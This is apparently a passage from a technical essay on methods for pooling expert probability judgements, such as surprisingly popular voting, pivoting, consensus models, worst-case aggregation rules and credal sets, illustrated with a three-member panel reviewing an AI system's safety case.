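The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but most people think it is Philadelphia because Philadelphia is large and famous. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked groups questions like "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" and had each person predict how the others would vote. People who wrongly said yes expected nearly everyone to agree with them, while those who said no mostly expected to be in the minority. "No" therefore got more votes than the group had predicted, and the rule is to choose this "surprisingly popular" answer.

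To see why it works, suppose 90 per cent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 per cent would say yes if it weren't. People know these two figures but not which one applies, so their predictions of the vote fall somewhere in between. Philadelphia isn't the capital, so the actual vote is 60 per cent, below the average prediction. If it were the capital, the vote would be 90 per cent, above the average prediction.

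Votes and stated confidence may not be enough to find the right answer. Prelec and colleagues show this with a model of two questions. The second is whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Shared prior for "yes" | 7/12 | 1/3 |
| Share voting yes if "yes" is correct | 20/21 | 2/3 |
| Share voting yes if "no" is correct | 2/3 | 1/6 |
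| Actual share voting yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of yes voters | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Confidence of no voters | 5/6 | 5/6 |
| Average predicted share voting yes | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The two questions have identical votes and confidence levels and differ only in the predictions. A linear or logarithmic pool with fixed weights does not use the predictions, so it must give the same answer to both questions and get one of them wrong.

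Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than a majority vote. On items where people also stated their confidence, it made 24.2 per cent fewer errors than a confidence-weighted vote. Compared with majority voting, it reduced errors by 48 per cent for state capitals but only 14 per cent for general knowledge, where most people predicted a fairly even split.

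The art study is probably the closest to a safety review, because it included professionals who shared a sensible general belief. They knew that expensive works are rare, so they tended to guess low. The average professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but their majority vote was right only 10 per cent of the time. The majority vote in effect counted their shared belief once for each voter. The surprisingly popular rule corrected for this by accepting a high price when only about a quarter of the votes favoured it.

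The rule may work less well for people who only think they are experts. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* tested it on forecasts. In one study, it did worse than other methods among the 32 participants who called themselves extremely knowledgeable, but it did best among those who had scored well on a knowledge test.

For the cyber case, the rule can't reject the safety claim, because all three assessors would vote "safe" and nobody can predict a "safe" share above 100 per cent. The panel could instead vote on whether the evidence justifies a probability of at least 0.90, which would give two votes for and one against. But one assessor changing their mind would then move the vote share by 33 percentage points.

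### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, work with the assessors' numbers instead of votes. Each assessor gives a judgement and predicts the average judgement of the others. In the simplest version of their method, the minimal pivot, the analyst calculates

corrected figure = mean judgement + (mean judgement − mean prediction)

The mean judgement in the cyber case is 0.817. If the mean prediction is 0.88, the corrected figure is 0.817 − 0.063, or about 0.75.

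The gap between 0.817 and 0.88 arises because the assessors share some of their evidence. Let s be the probability that the shared evidence supports, and t the probability that an assessor's private evidence supports. If the assessor gives private evidence a weight of w, their judgement is

f = (1−w)s + wt

The assessor knows that the others have also seen the shared evidence, but has to guess what their private evidence shows. The best guess is the assessor's own judgement, f, so the prediction is

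g = (1−w)s + wf

Shared evidence therefore influences the prediction twice, directly and through f, so predictions stay closer to s than judgements do. If w is one half and s is 0.943, the example gives the following results.

| Assessor | Private evidence | Judgement | Prediction of the others' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security specialist | 0.957 | 0.95 | 0.947 |
| Evaluation specialist | 0.857 | 0.90 | 0.922 |
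| Human-factors specialist | 0.257 | 0.60 | 0.772 |
| Mean | 0.69 | 0.817 | 0.88 |

There are four equally strong bodies of evidence, one shared and three private, so the shared evidence should get a quarter of the total weight. The plain average of the judgements gives it half. The correct weighting gives (0.943 + 3 × 0.69)/4 = 0.753, the same as the minimal pivot. The match is exact because there are three assessors and w is one half. A Bayesian decision-maker had to know what the assessors believed before they saw their separate evidence, and the second question is an indirect way to find out.

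In a large crowd, the private evidence should outweigh the shared evidence almost completely, and the minimal pivot doesn't correct enough. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes doubling the correction, which gives 0.69 in the example. On data from twelve experiments, the minimal pivot had a smaller typical error than the plain average every time. Its advantage ranged from less than 2 per cent for basketball games to 29 per cent in one set of coin-flip experiments. The doubled correction did better than all the other methods in eight of the twelve.

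Those groups had at least 46 members. When Rilling drew smaller groups from the same data, the doubled correction performed poorly with about five people. It also overcorrects in the cyber example, because three assessors' private evidence isn't enough to make the shared evidence irrelevant.

Pivoting also seems less suited to claims that are very likely to be true. In an experiment with biased coins, Palley and Soll found that the minimal pivot helped most when the true chance of heads was near 0.5 and less when it was near 0 or 1. They think some participants leaned towards believing the coins were fair. The formula can also give a probability above 1. If the mean judgement is 0.98 and the mean prediction is 0.95, the corrected figure is 1.01.

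### Predicting colleagues in other fields

The theory behind these methods assumes that assessors know what kind of evidence the others are likely to have. That is plausible for dermatologists looking at the same photographs, but a human-factors specialist may have little idea how convincing a security specialist will find a set of hacking exercises.

The human-factors specialist could reasonably predict a figure much higher or lower than 0.77 without changing their own opinion of the system, which is 0.60. If they realise that nobody else has thought about executives who delay a shutdown, they might predict 0.93, and the corrected figure falls to 0.70. If they assume that everyone else has, they might predict 0.65, and the corrected figure rises to 0.79.

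An assessor with no idea what the others think might predict 0.5. Prelec and colleagues point out that these guesses only move the surprisingly popular result closer to the majority's. The guesses do more damage in pivoting. If all three assessors predicted 0.5, the corrected figure would be 1.13. Assessors who predicted their own judgement would do less harm, and if everyone did this the correction would be zero.

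McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, had data in which art professionals and graduate students predicted each other's answers as well as those of their own group. They analysed only the predictions within each group, so they did not test predictions across fields. Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, cite newer methods for finite groups whose members may be of different types, which is closer to a review panel's situation.

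Other researchers use the predictions to decide whom to believe. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, report that their method significantly outperformed existing ones on 500 true-or-false problems. Zhang, Jahani and colleagues (2025), in *The Power of Meta-Prediction Accuracy*, propose a simpler signal, how accurately each person predicts the others' answers. They report that knowing this improves people's judgements more than knowing how confident others are or what the majority believes.

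In the cyber case, the other two assessors average 0.925. A human-factors specialist who predicted 0.93 for that average would be the panel's best predictor by far, while one who predicted 0.65 would be its worst. The signal would therefore reward the specialist for knowing what colleagues had overlooked, which is useful but not the same as being right about the shutdown.

*Leveraging Collective Advice-Taking Behavior to Infer Accuracy* describes a method that requires no predictions. The analyst groups people with similar estimates, shows them a piece of advice such as the overall average, and infers from their reactions which group is more accurate. Specialists therefore don't have to guess about other fields, but a "group" on a three-member panel may be one person.

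Assessors can also manipulate the result through their predictions. If the security specialist wants the system approved and predicts 0.50 instead of 0.947, the corrected figure rises from 0.753 to 0.90, just enough to meet the decision-maker's threshold. The specialist hasn't said anything false about the system and could plausibly claim not to know what the others thought.

To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest scoring assessors with the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards accurate predictions of the group's answers and answers that are more common than the group predicted. In theory, honest answers earn the best score, and *Whose data can we trust* notes that people have used the method both where the truth was known and where it wasn't. On a panel of three, however, each assessor's vote is a third of the total, so giving an answer makes it noticeably more common. The reward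 would also have to matter more to the assessor than whether the system is approved.

The predictions are useful only if the analyst collects them before the assessors confer. Once the assessors have heard one another's figures, they can predict those figures perfectly. The mean prediction then equals the mean judgement, so the correction disappears even if the assessors shared nearly all their evidence.

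### Inferring competence from agreement

When people who haven't conferred keep giving the same answers, it may be because they know the answers. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) reports six experiments with 1,197 people in the United Kingdom. Participants considered informants more competent when the informants agreed, though less so when the informants were systematically biased.

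Cultural consensus theory, which Romney, Weller and Batchelder introduced in 1986 to study shared beliefs, turns this idea into a calculation. In a simple version for true-or-false questions, assessor i knows the answer with probability Dᵢ and otherwise tosses a coin. Two assessors agree whenever both know the answer, and half the time otherwise, so

agreement rate = (1 + D₁D₂)/2

If c₁₂ is twice the agreement rate of assessors 1 and 2, minus 1, then c₁₂ = D₁D₂. With three assessors there are three such equations, and the solution for the first assessor is

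D₁ = √(c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃)

The assessor's accuracy is (1 + D₁)/2, because half of the guesses are right. Two invented panels each judge a long list of leaf claims.

| | Independent errors | Shared faulty test |
|---|---|---|
| Security and evaluation agree | 86% | 100% |
| Security and human factors agree | 77% | 66% |
| Evaluation and human factors agree | 74% | 66% |
| Inferred accuracy (security, evaluation, human factors) | 95%, 90%, 80% | 100%, 100%, 66% |
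| True accuracy | 95%, 90%, 80% | 70%, 70%, 90% |

In the first panel, the method recovers each assessor's accuracy without an answer key. The analyst can then weight each assessor's vote by the log-odds that the assessor is right. If the security specialist calls a claim true and the other two call it false, the odds that it is false are (9 × 4)/19, or about 1.9 to 1, assuming even odds beforehand.

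In the second panel, the security and evaluation specialists both follow a test that is wrong about 30 per cent of the claims. They always agree, so the model estimates that they are never wrong and ranks the most accurate assessor last. The analyst can't detect the mistake from the answers, because these agreement rates fit the model perfectly. A larger panel lets the analyst check whether a single pattern explains most of the agreement, but a panel whose members nearly all trust the same faulty test would pass that check too.

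Dawid and Skene's 1979 model gives each assessor separate error rates for true and false claims. This is useful in a safety review, where accepting a false claim is usually worse than rejecting a true one. The analyst starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's, and counts how often each assessor wrongly accepts or rejects a claim when judged against them. She then uses these error rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability of each answer, and repeats both steps until the results settle. If only three of 60 leaf claims are false, the estimate of how often an assessor accepts false claims depends on just three answers. The procedure also assumes that errors are independent, so it can give assessors low error rates when they make the same mistakes.

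McCoy and Prelec try to correct the majority's mistakes by also using people's predictions of others' answers. In their model, each person receives a signal that points to one answer. A signal must be more common when its answer is correct than when it isn't, but it can be the most common signal in both cases. For instance, if 80 per cent of people receive the signal for "safe" when a system is safe, and 70 per cent do when it isn't, the majority will vote "safe" either way. The model estimates both percentages from people's predictions and compares them with the actual vote. Across several questions, it also estimates each person's expertise, meaning how much more likely they are than others to receive the correct signal.

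When applied to one question at a time, the model made 27 per cent fewer errors than majority voting on the 490 items that Prelec and colleagues had used. Its estimates of expertise correlated at 0.79 with actual accuracy across the 220 participants, against 0.74 for a version of cultural consensus theory. When McCoy and Prelec removed the predictions, the results almost matched the majority vote. The predictions can help the model find the right answer when only a knowledgeable minority gives it, but they can't help if the whole panel trusts the faulty test.

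These studies had more people than a typical review panel. The smallest groups were 12 and 13 dermatologists, who each judged 60 images. In a panel of three, the share voting "safe" can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent, which makes it hard to distinguish an expected 70 per cent from an expected 80. Romney, Weller and Batchelder calculated that an analyst using their method needs at least 29 people to be highly confident of classifying 95 per cent of the answers correctly if average competence is 0.5, and fewer if it is higher.

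One safety case may also provide too few claims to estimate accuracy reliably. For example, the three assessors might judge 20 leaf claims, with the security and evaluation specialists agreeing on 17 and each of the other pairs on 15. The security specialist's inferred accuracy would then be 92 per cent. If that specialist had agreed with the human-factors specialist on two more claims, the estimate would be 99.5 per cent, and the specialist's weight would more than double.

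Using more claims helps only if they all concern the same subject. Cultural consensus theory assumes that someone who judges some claims well will judge the rest well, which is doubtful for a panel of specialists. The human-factors specialist, for example, may be guessing about hacking exercises and so disagree with the others. The model would then give the specialist less weight on every claim, even the one about emergency shutdowns.

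An assessor who wants more weight has an incentive to give the answers the others are likely to give. If the human-factors specialist expects both colleagues to accept the emergency protocol, objecting to it will make the specialist look less competent.

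## Pooling rules with a worst-case guarantee

Sometimes a panel has only the assessors' probabilities, with no seed questions, no predictions of colleagues' answers and no long list of claims on which to compare the assessors. One way to choose a pooling rule in that case is to work out how badly each rule could go wrong and pick the one whose worst case is least bad.

### Regret against an all-knowing pooler

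Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky (2018) formalised this idea in *Robust Forecast Aggregation*. In their model, two assessors start from the same prior, see some private evidence each, and honestly report the probability that follows by Bayes' rule. The pooler, who combines the reports, doesn't know the prior or what kind of evidence the assessors saw. She also deals with them only once, so she can't learn from experience, which fairly describes many safety reviews.

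Arieli and colleagues score her answer by squared loss. If she gives a claim a probability of p, she loses (1−p)² if it is true and p² if it is false, so an answer of 0.9 costs her 0.01 or 0.81. They compare her with an imaginary pooler who knows the prior, how the evidence arose and the evidence itself. On average, her extra loss equals the squared distance between the two poolers' answers. The regret of a rule is this extra loss in the worst situation:

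regret = largest possible average of (her answer − all-knowing pooler's answer)²

The square root of the regret is easier to interpret. A regret of 0.04 means her answers are typically within 0.2 of the all-knowing pooler's.

The comparison matters because every rule does badly if the assessors know nothing. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) points out that the worst-case loss alone therefore can't separate good rules from bad ones.

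The linear pool does poorly on this test. Suppose the prior is 0.5, one assessor learns nothing and the other learns the truth. The reports are then 0.5 and either 0 or 1, and their average is 0.25 away from the right answer, so the regret is 0.0625. Always following the more extreme report is worse, with a regret of at least 0.0714. For example, that rule picks 0.2 when a poorly informed assessor says 0.2 and a better informed one says 0.7.

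### Guessing the prior from the reports

If the assessors' evidence is conditionally independent, the pooler can multiply their odds and divide once by the prior odds, but she has to know the prior. Arieli and colleagues suggest that she use the mean of the two reports, m, as a guess. Their average-prior rule is

pooled odds = O₁ × O₂ ÷ (m/(1−m))

The security specialist's probability of 0.95 and the human-factors specialist's 0.60 correspond to odds of 19 and 1.5. Their mean probability is 0.775, or odds of 3.44. Multiplying the two specialists' odds and dividing by the odds of the mean gives pooled odds of 19 × 1.5/3.44 = 8.27, a probability of 0.892. The linear pool gives 0.775 and the logarithmic pool gives 0.842.

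Two reports provide little information about the assessors' prior, so the guess may be far off. The right answer would be 0.966 if the true prior were 0.5, and 0.76 if it were 0.9.

The average-prior rule can also be written as a weighted average of the reports, in which a report of p has a weight proportional to 1/(p(1−p)). The security specialist gets 0.83 of the weight and the human-factors specialist 0.17, because the security specialist's report of 0.95 is closer to certainty. The result always lies between the two reports, and if both assessors report 0.90, the rule gives 0.90.

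Arieli and colleagues use the same weights when one of two assessors has all of the other's evidence plus more, but the pooler doesn't know which one. If the reports are more than 0.4 apart, they take the square roots of the weights to make them less unequal. This rule has a regret of about 0.0225, and they prove that no other rule does better in that setting.

### How low the regret can go

No rule can reduce the regret to zero, because different situations can produce the same reports. Suppose the prior is either 0.19 or 0.81, and the pooler doesn't know which. With the low prior, each assessor reports either 0 or 0.5, and with the high prior, either 1 or 0.5. If both report 0.5 and the prior was 0.19, each has found evidence for the claim, and together their evidence justifies 0.81. If the prior was 0.81, the right answer is 0.19. The pooler can do no better than answer 0.5, which is about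 0.309 away from the right answer in both cases. Both assessors report 0.5 with a probability of about 0.236, so the pooler's regret is at least 0.236 × 0.309², or about 0.0225.

This limit applies to every rule for two assessors with conditionally independent evidence. The average-prior rule comes fairly close, at 0.0260, and Arieli and colleagues reduced that to 0.0250 by adjusting the guess slightly. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, reached 0.0226 by treating the problem as a game in which the pooler picks a rule and an opponent picks the situation. A computer finds a good rule for the pooler, but that rule has no simple formula.

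Chen and colleagues found a formula that does equally well. It adds the assessors' log-odds, L₁ and L₂, and multiplies the sum by a fixed number:

pooled log-odds = α × (L₁ + L₂)

With α = 0.5 this rule is the logarithmic pool, and with α = 1 it is the Bayesian rule for independent assessors who started at even odds. The best α is about 0.5168, slightly above the logarithmic pool's 0.5, and its regret is just under 0.0226. With this α, the rule gives 0.850 for reports of 0.95 and 0.60. As with the average-prior rule, the regret comes from a computer search for the worst situation.

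Even a regret of 0.0226 allows a typical error of 0.15, which is large when the acceptance threshold is 0.90. The guarantee is also an average over all the reports the assessors might have made, so it does not limit the error for the particular pair of reports the decision-maker receives.

### Unrestricted dependence

These low figures depend on conditional independence or on one assessor knowing everything the other knows. Arieli and colleagues prove that without some such restriction, no rule can guarantee a regret below 0.25. The pooler can guarantee 0.25 by ignoring both assessors and always answering one half.

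Suppose an emergency protocol has two versions. The software uses one and the staff have trained on one, with all four combinations equally likely. The system is safe if the two match and unsafe otherwise. The security specialist learns which version the software uses, and the human-factors specialist learns which one the staff know. Neither fact alone changes the probability that the system is safe, so both specialists report 0.5. Someone who knew both facts would know whether the system is safe, but the pooler receives two reports of 0.5 in every case.

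Arieli and colleagues show that the limit is still 0.25 under an arguably fairer comparison, where the pooler's rival knows how the evidence arose but sees only the reports, not the evidence itself.

A panel that always reported a probability of 0.5 would reject every safety case at any threshold above 0.5, and it wouldn't need assessors. The worst-case approach lets a panel avoid ranking its members, but a useful guarantee still requires someone to judge how the assessors' evidence is related, which is part of what a meta-expert would have done.

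Adding assessors doesn't solve the problem either, even if their evidence is conditionally independent and equally good. Suppose 1,000 assessors report, and 750 say 0.75 while 250 say 0.25. This is the pattern to expect if they started at 0.5 and the claim is true, but also if they started at 0.7 and the claim is false. An all-knowing pooler could tell the two situations apart, but one who doesn't know the prior can't. Arieli and colleagues prove that the best guarantee approaches 0.25 as the panel grows. Their formula, 1/4 − 3√(ln n/n) for n assessors, is above zero only for panels of about a thousand or more, so it gives no useful bound for a panel of three.

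Past reports can help even if nobody learned whether the claims were true, because an honest Bayesian's reports average out to the prior. If the specialists' reports on comparable safety cases average 0.8, the pooler can use 0.8 as the prior and combine reports of 0.95 and 0.60 into 0.877. Chen and colleagues note that, for true-or-false claims and conditionally independent evidence, knowing the prior eliminates the regret. With unrestricted dependence, the limit stays at 0.25.

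### Unknown risk levels

The top claim of a safety case is true or false, so someone with perfect evidence could be certain about it. Some other questions would stay uncertain however much anyone knew. For example, even an assessor who knew that the managers were well drilled could only give a probability that they would shut the system down in time in the next emergency.

Chen and colleagues study this kind of question, assuming two underlying risk levels that the pooler doesn't know. For example, the two levels might be that managers never shut down in time, or that they do so in five out of six emergencies. The levels might instead be one out of six and always. In both cases, the evidence may lead an assessor to report 1/6 or 5/6.

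Suppose one assessor says 1/6 and the other says 5/6. The right answer depends on which of the two situations the pooler is in, and she can't tell. In the first, an assessor could say 5/6 only after seeing conclusive evidence of the better level, so the right answer is 5/6. In the second, an assessor could say 1/6 only after seeing conclusive evidence of the worse level, so the right answer is 1/6.

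When the levels are unknown, the lowest possible regret for conditionally independent evidence rises from 0.0225 to 0.0234. The best α rises to 0.585, which gives a regret of 0.0255, and the average-prior rule's regret rises to 0.0311.

| Rule for two conditionally independent assessors | Result for 0.95 and 0.60 | Regret, true-or-false claim | Regret, unknown risk levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
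| Linear pool | 0.775 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Average-prior rule | 0.892 | 0.0260 | 0.0311 |
| Log-odds rule, α = 0.5168 | 0.850 | 0.0226 | – |
| Log-odds rule, α = 0.585 | 0.877 | – | 0.0255 |
| Limit for any rule | – | 0.0225 | 0.0234 |

### Extremising

Extremising a pooled probability means moving it further from a reference point, usually one half. The log-odds rule extremises the logarithmic pool. When both assessors give 0.90, the result is 0.906 with α = 0.5168 and 0.929 with α = 0.585. The rule that Guo and colleagues computed also gives a result above 0.90 in this case. They cite earlier experiments in which extremising the average often improved it.

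Extremising can help when assessors have separate evidence, because averaging ignores how that evidence adds up. But the evidence moves assessors away from their prior, which may not be one half. In a weather example from Guo and colleagues, the prior probability of rain is 0.3 and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 0.5. The right answer is 0.7, yet extremising away from one half would leave 0.5 unchanged. Extremising this way does more harm when the prior is high. If two assessors start at 0.9 and both fall to 0.80, their combined evidence justifies only 0.64. Extremising away from one half would instead push the pooled figure above 0.80, making the panel more confident than either assessor even though both had found something wrong.

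Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, therefore move the average away from the prior by a constant factor. They prove that this gives a much better guarantee than any rule that doesn't use the prior. Their result requires the assessors' evidence to meet a condition they call projective substitutes, which *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains as diminishing returns from each further piece of evidence. The two versions of the emergency protocol break that condition, because the second fact is worth far more than the first.

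The three assessors' reports average 0.817. If the adjustment multiplies the distance between this average and the prior by 1.5, a prior of 0.5 gives 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.317 = 0.975. A prior of 0.9 gives 0.775, which is below the average, so the same adjustment can turn a pass into a fail.

The right factor also depends on how much evidence the assessors share. If all three relied on the same evidence, the average is already correct and the factor should be 1. If each has a separate piece of the answer and the pieces add up, it should be 3. A factor of 1.5 achieves three quarters of the possible improvement over the prior in both cases, measured by squared loss. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that no constant factor can guarantee more than 4k/(k+1)² of that improvement for k assessors. This limit is 0.75 for three assessors and falls towards zero as the panel grows.

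### Biased and dishonest assessors

So far we have assumed that the assessors are ideal Bayesians, and the rules can go badly wrong when they aren't. If the security specialist is overconfident and reports 0.99 instead of 0.95, the average-prior rule raises the pooled figure from 0.892 to 0.975, because it gives more weight to reports near certainty. The log-odds rule with α = 0.5168 raises it from 0.850 to 0.930. Both increases cross a threshold of 0.90, whereas the linear pool rises only from 0.775 to 0.795.

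Kong, Wang and Wang (2024), in *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation*, study assessors who give too little weight to the prior. They describe the error by a number λ between 0 and 1:

reported odds = (prior odds)^λ × likelihood ratio

An ideal Bayesian has λ = 1, and someone who ignores the prior has λ = 0. A moderate bias can make the reports easier to combine. When the pooler multiplies the odds from two reports, the product contains the prior odds to the power of 2λ, but the correct answer contains them to the power of 1. If λ is one half, the product is exactly right and she doesn't need to know the prior. For reports of 0.95 and 0.60, she gets odds of 28.5, or a probability of 0.966.

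She is unlikely to know λ, so Kong and colleagues propose dividing the product of the odds by (m/(1−m))^0.4, where m is again the mean report. This gives 0.946 in the example. The rule's regret is at most about 0.013 above the best possible for every λ, while the average-prior rule's regret is at least 0.051 above it for some λ.

Kong and colleagues found that real people fitted the model poorly. They collected predictions in tens of thousands of different situations, and about 57 per cent of the predictions fell outside the range between ignoring the prior and using it correctly. About 19 per cent repeated the prior. Over the whole sample, the plain average had a lower average loss than the new rules, although some of the new rules did better than it when the researchers kept only predictions within the range. The study measured average performance, so it doesn't contradict the worst-case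 results, but it weakens the case for choosing a rule on the assumption that assessors are nearly Bayesian.

Guo and Kong consider a panel of assessors who each vote yes or no. Up to k of them may be dishonest and vote however they like, knowing the truth and one another's votes. The honest assessors are equally accurate, but their errors may be related. If the loss is the absolute difference between the pooled probability and the truth, the best rule is to discard the k lowest and k highest votes and average the rest. This rule is best only if dishonest assessors are a small enough share of the panel, and that share can be larger when honest votes are more informative.

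With three assessors and one possible liar, the rule keeps only the middle vote, which is the majority's. Applied to the panel's probabilities, it would discard 0.95 and 0.60 and keep 0.90, which just meets the threshold. However, Guo and Kong's proof covers votes, not probabilities. Trimming would also remove the only assessor who has doubts about the shutdown, because the rule cannot distinguish an honest lone dissenter from a bribed one.

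Under squared loss, the best rule depends on the prior and on how often honest assessors vote yes when the claim is true and when it is false. If the pooler knows only the prior, her best answer is the prior itself. If she knows none of these figures, her best answer is again one half, with a regret of 0.25, even if everyone is honest.

### False reassurance and false alarm

Squared loss gives the same penalty to an answer of 0.9 for a false claim and an answer of 0.1 for a true one. In a safety review, the first error could lead to a catastrophe and the second to a delay. A defender of these rules could reply that the decision-maker should account for this difference when she sets the threshold for accepting a system. For instance, if accepting an unsafe system is nine times as bad as rejecting a safe one, she should require a probability of at least 0.9 that the system is safe.

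That reply would be good if the pooled figure were the correct probability, but a worst-case rule produces a compromise between situations the pooler can't tell apart. When both assessors said 0.5 and the right answer was either 0.19 or 0.81, she chose the midpoint because squared loss penalises errors in either direction equally. If she weights squared error nine times as heavily when her answer is too high, the choice that minimises her worst-case loss is about 0.35. A strict threshold doesn't make this correction, because she applies it only after the rule has produced the compromise.

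Most of the low guarantees cover only two assessors. A panel of three could extend the average-prior rule by taking the mean of all three reports as the prior and dividing the product of the odds by the prior odds twice. For reports of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, this gives 0.928 and the case passes, whereas the logarithmic pool gives 0.864 and the case fails. The guarantee of 0.0260 is proved only for two assessors, so a developer who relied on the 0.928 could not claim it. A decision-maker who mainly fears false reassurance might prefer an acceptance rule that favours caution and doesn't reduce the opinions to one number.

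## Keeping the range of opinion instead of one number

A decision-maker who has no grounds for weighting the assessors can keep the range of their opinions instead of merging them. For example, she might record that the panel's probabilities for the safety claim run from 0.60 to 0.95, and then consider what to do given that range.

The argument for keeping the range is that any single figure would be more precise than her evidence. The same three reports gave 0.817 in a linear pool, 0.864 in a logarithmic pool and 0.996 in a multiplicative one, and she can't tell from the reports which pool to use. A single figure also hides how much the assessors disagreed, since the linear pool would also have given 0.817 if all three had said 0.817.

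The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the point with two coins. Someone who has seen a hundred tosses of one coin, about half of them heads, gives heads a probability of 0.5. Someone who knows nothing about the other coin may also say 0.5, having no reason to favour either side. People who keep a range would give 0.5 for the familiar coin and the whole range from 0 to 1 for the unfamiliar one. Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference appears later, because one more toss will change the second opinion much more than the first. That is true, but a regulator often has to decide before more evidence arrives.

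### Levi's sets of probabilities

The philosopher Isaac Levi has defended this view since *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). He holds that rational people should often work out what to do using a set of permissible probability functions, which he calls a credal set, rather than treating exactly one as right. They may do so deliberately, rather than because they are unsure of their own minds. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, he says someone may coolly judge that "making a numerically determinate judgement would be unwarranted and arbitrary".

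Levi meant these sets to represent conflict, and he thought one person could be in conflict in the same way as a committee. A review panel is an actual committee, and each assessor's opinion is a member of the set.

Levi also includes every weighted average of the conflicting opinions. An average is a possible way to settle the conflict, and he thinks someone suspending judgement shouldn't rule it out. The example's credal set is therefore the whole interval from 0.60 to 0.95, including figures such as 0.75 that nobody gave. Other writers leave the averages out, and *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) notes that the definition of a credal set doesn't require them.

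The choice matters when the panel judges several claims at once. The two assessors who gave each safeguard a 0.1 or a 0.5 chance of failing agreed that the failures were independent, and averaging their opinions lost that agreement. A set that contains only their two opinions keeps it, but Levi's larger set does not, because it also contains the average. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) raises this difficulty, but also shows that if assessors who share the same values all think an action is best, it remains best on every average of their probabilities.

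### Deciding from a set

Suppose the decision-maker can reject the system, allow a limited trial or approve full release. She values rejection at zero. Full release gains 1 if the system is safe and loses 9 if it isn't, so it beats rejection only if the probability of safety is above 0.90. The trial gains 0.5 or loses 1.5 in the same two cases, so its threshold is 0.75. The table shows the expected gain from each option, using each assessor's probability of safety.

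| Probability of "safe" | Reject | Limited trial | Full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (security) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.90 (evaluation) | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.60 (human factors) | 0 | −0.3 | −3 |

Each option is best on one assessor's figure, so she needs a rule for choosing among them.

The most cautious rule judges each option by its worst result across the set of opinions. The trial's worst result is −0.3 and full release's is −3, so she rejects the system. This worst case covers only the opinions on the panel, whereas the regret rules covered every way the assessors' evidence might have arisen. *Convex Imprecise Previsions* describes taking the lowest expert value as a prudent way to pool opinions, and allows the decision-maker to subtract a margin for an expert she distrusts. She would again have to judge the expert to choose that margin.

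Under a dominance rule, she drops an option only if another one does better on every figure in the set. Here she can't drop any of the options. If the human-factors specialist had said 0.80, the trial would beat rejection on all three figures, and only the trial and full release would remain.

Levi's own rule, E-admissibility, permits any option that is best on at least one probability in the set. If the panel had only the security and human-factors specialists, the trial would not be best on either specialist's figure. But it is best at 0.80, which lies between their figures, so Levi would permit it, while someone who left the averages out of the set would not.

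Both dominance and E-admissibility can leave several options, as they do here. A safety review treats a system as unsafe until the developer's argument is convincing, so the decision-maker can choose among them by rejecting the system unless some form of approval beats rejection on every figure. In this example, the cautious rule leads to the same decision.

### Ranges that widen with the stakes

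A minor decision seems to need less caution than a potentially disastrous one. Hill (2026), in *Confidence, aggregation and decision*, represents an opinion as nested sets of probabilities. The narrowest set contains the best guess. Wider sets support fewer conclusions, but with more confidence. The decision-maker may rely on a narrow set when little is at stake, but needs a wider one as the stakes rise.

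His method works on single reports too. Each assessor's stated probability becomes the centre of that assessor's nested sets, and other probabilities become less plausible the further they are from it. If the decision-maker measures distance by the squared difference and averages it across the panel with equal weights, she gets nested ranges centred on the linear pool's 0.817. She might then use 0.80 to 0.83 for a minor decision, such as an internal test, and 0.70 to 0.93 for a major one, such as a public release. If both required a probability of at least 0.80, only the internal test would pass.

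Ordinary expected gains can't distinguish these two decisions. If she multiplies every gain and loss by a thousand, the best option stays the same.

The centre depends on how she combines the distances. If she judges each probability by its distance from the furthest assessor instead of its average distance from all of them, the centre moves to 0.775, midway between the extremes. If she uses the distance from the nearest assessor, the innermost set consists of the three original reports. The method therefore allows her either to pool the reports or to keep them separate, and she still has to choose between the two.

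Hill's approach also deals with agreement that conceals disagreement. He imagines a central bank committee with a labour-market specialist and a property specialist. The first thinks a rise in interest rates has a 0.9 chance of doing little harm to the labour market and a 0.1 chance of doing little harm to property. The second thinks the reverse. Both give a probability of 0.09 to little harm in both markets, so every linear pool gives 0.09, and a credal set would show no disagreement about it. But if each specialist gets three quarters of the weight on their own subject, the probability of little harm is 0.7 in each market, so the probability for both must be at least 0.4. The same kind of agreement could mislead a safety panel that asks only about the top claim.

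To apply this, someone has to know who is expert in what. A meta-expert would also have to know how good each expert is, which job titles and publications show less reliably than the expert's field. The decision-maker must also choose how quickly the ranges widen, and Hill treats that choice as a matter of how cautious the decision-maker is.

Roussos argues that opinion pools depend on value judgements hidden in the choice of scoring rule, then adapts the confidence approach for insurers whose hurricane models disagree. A regulator who uses nested ranges makes value judgements too, but she can publish them as a policy on caution without saying anything about the assessors.

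### How much a doubt allows

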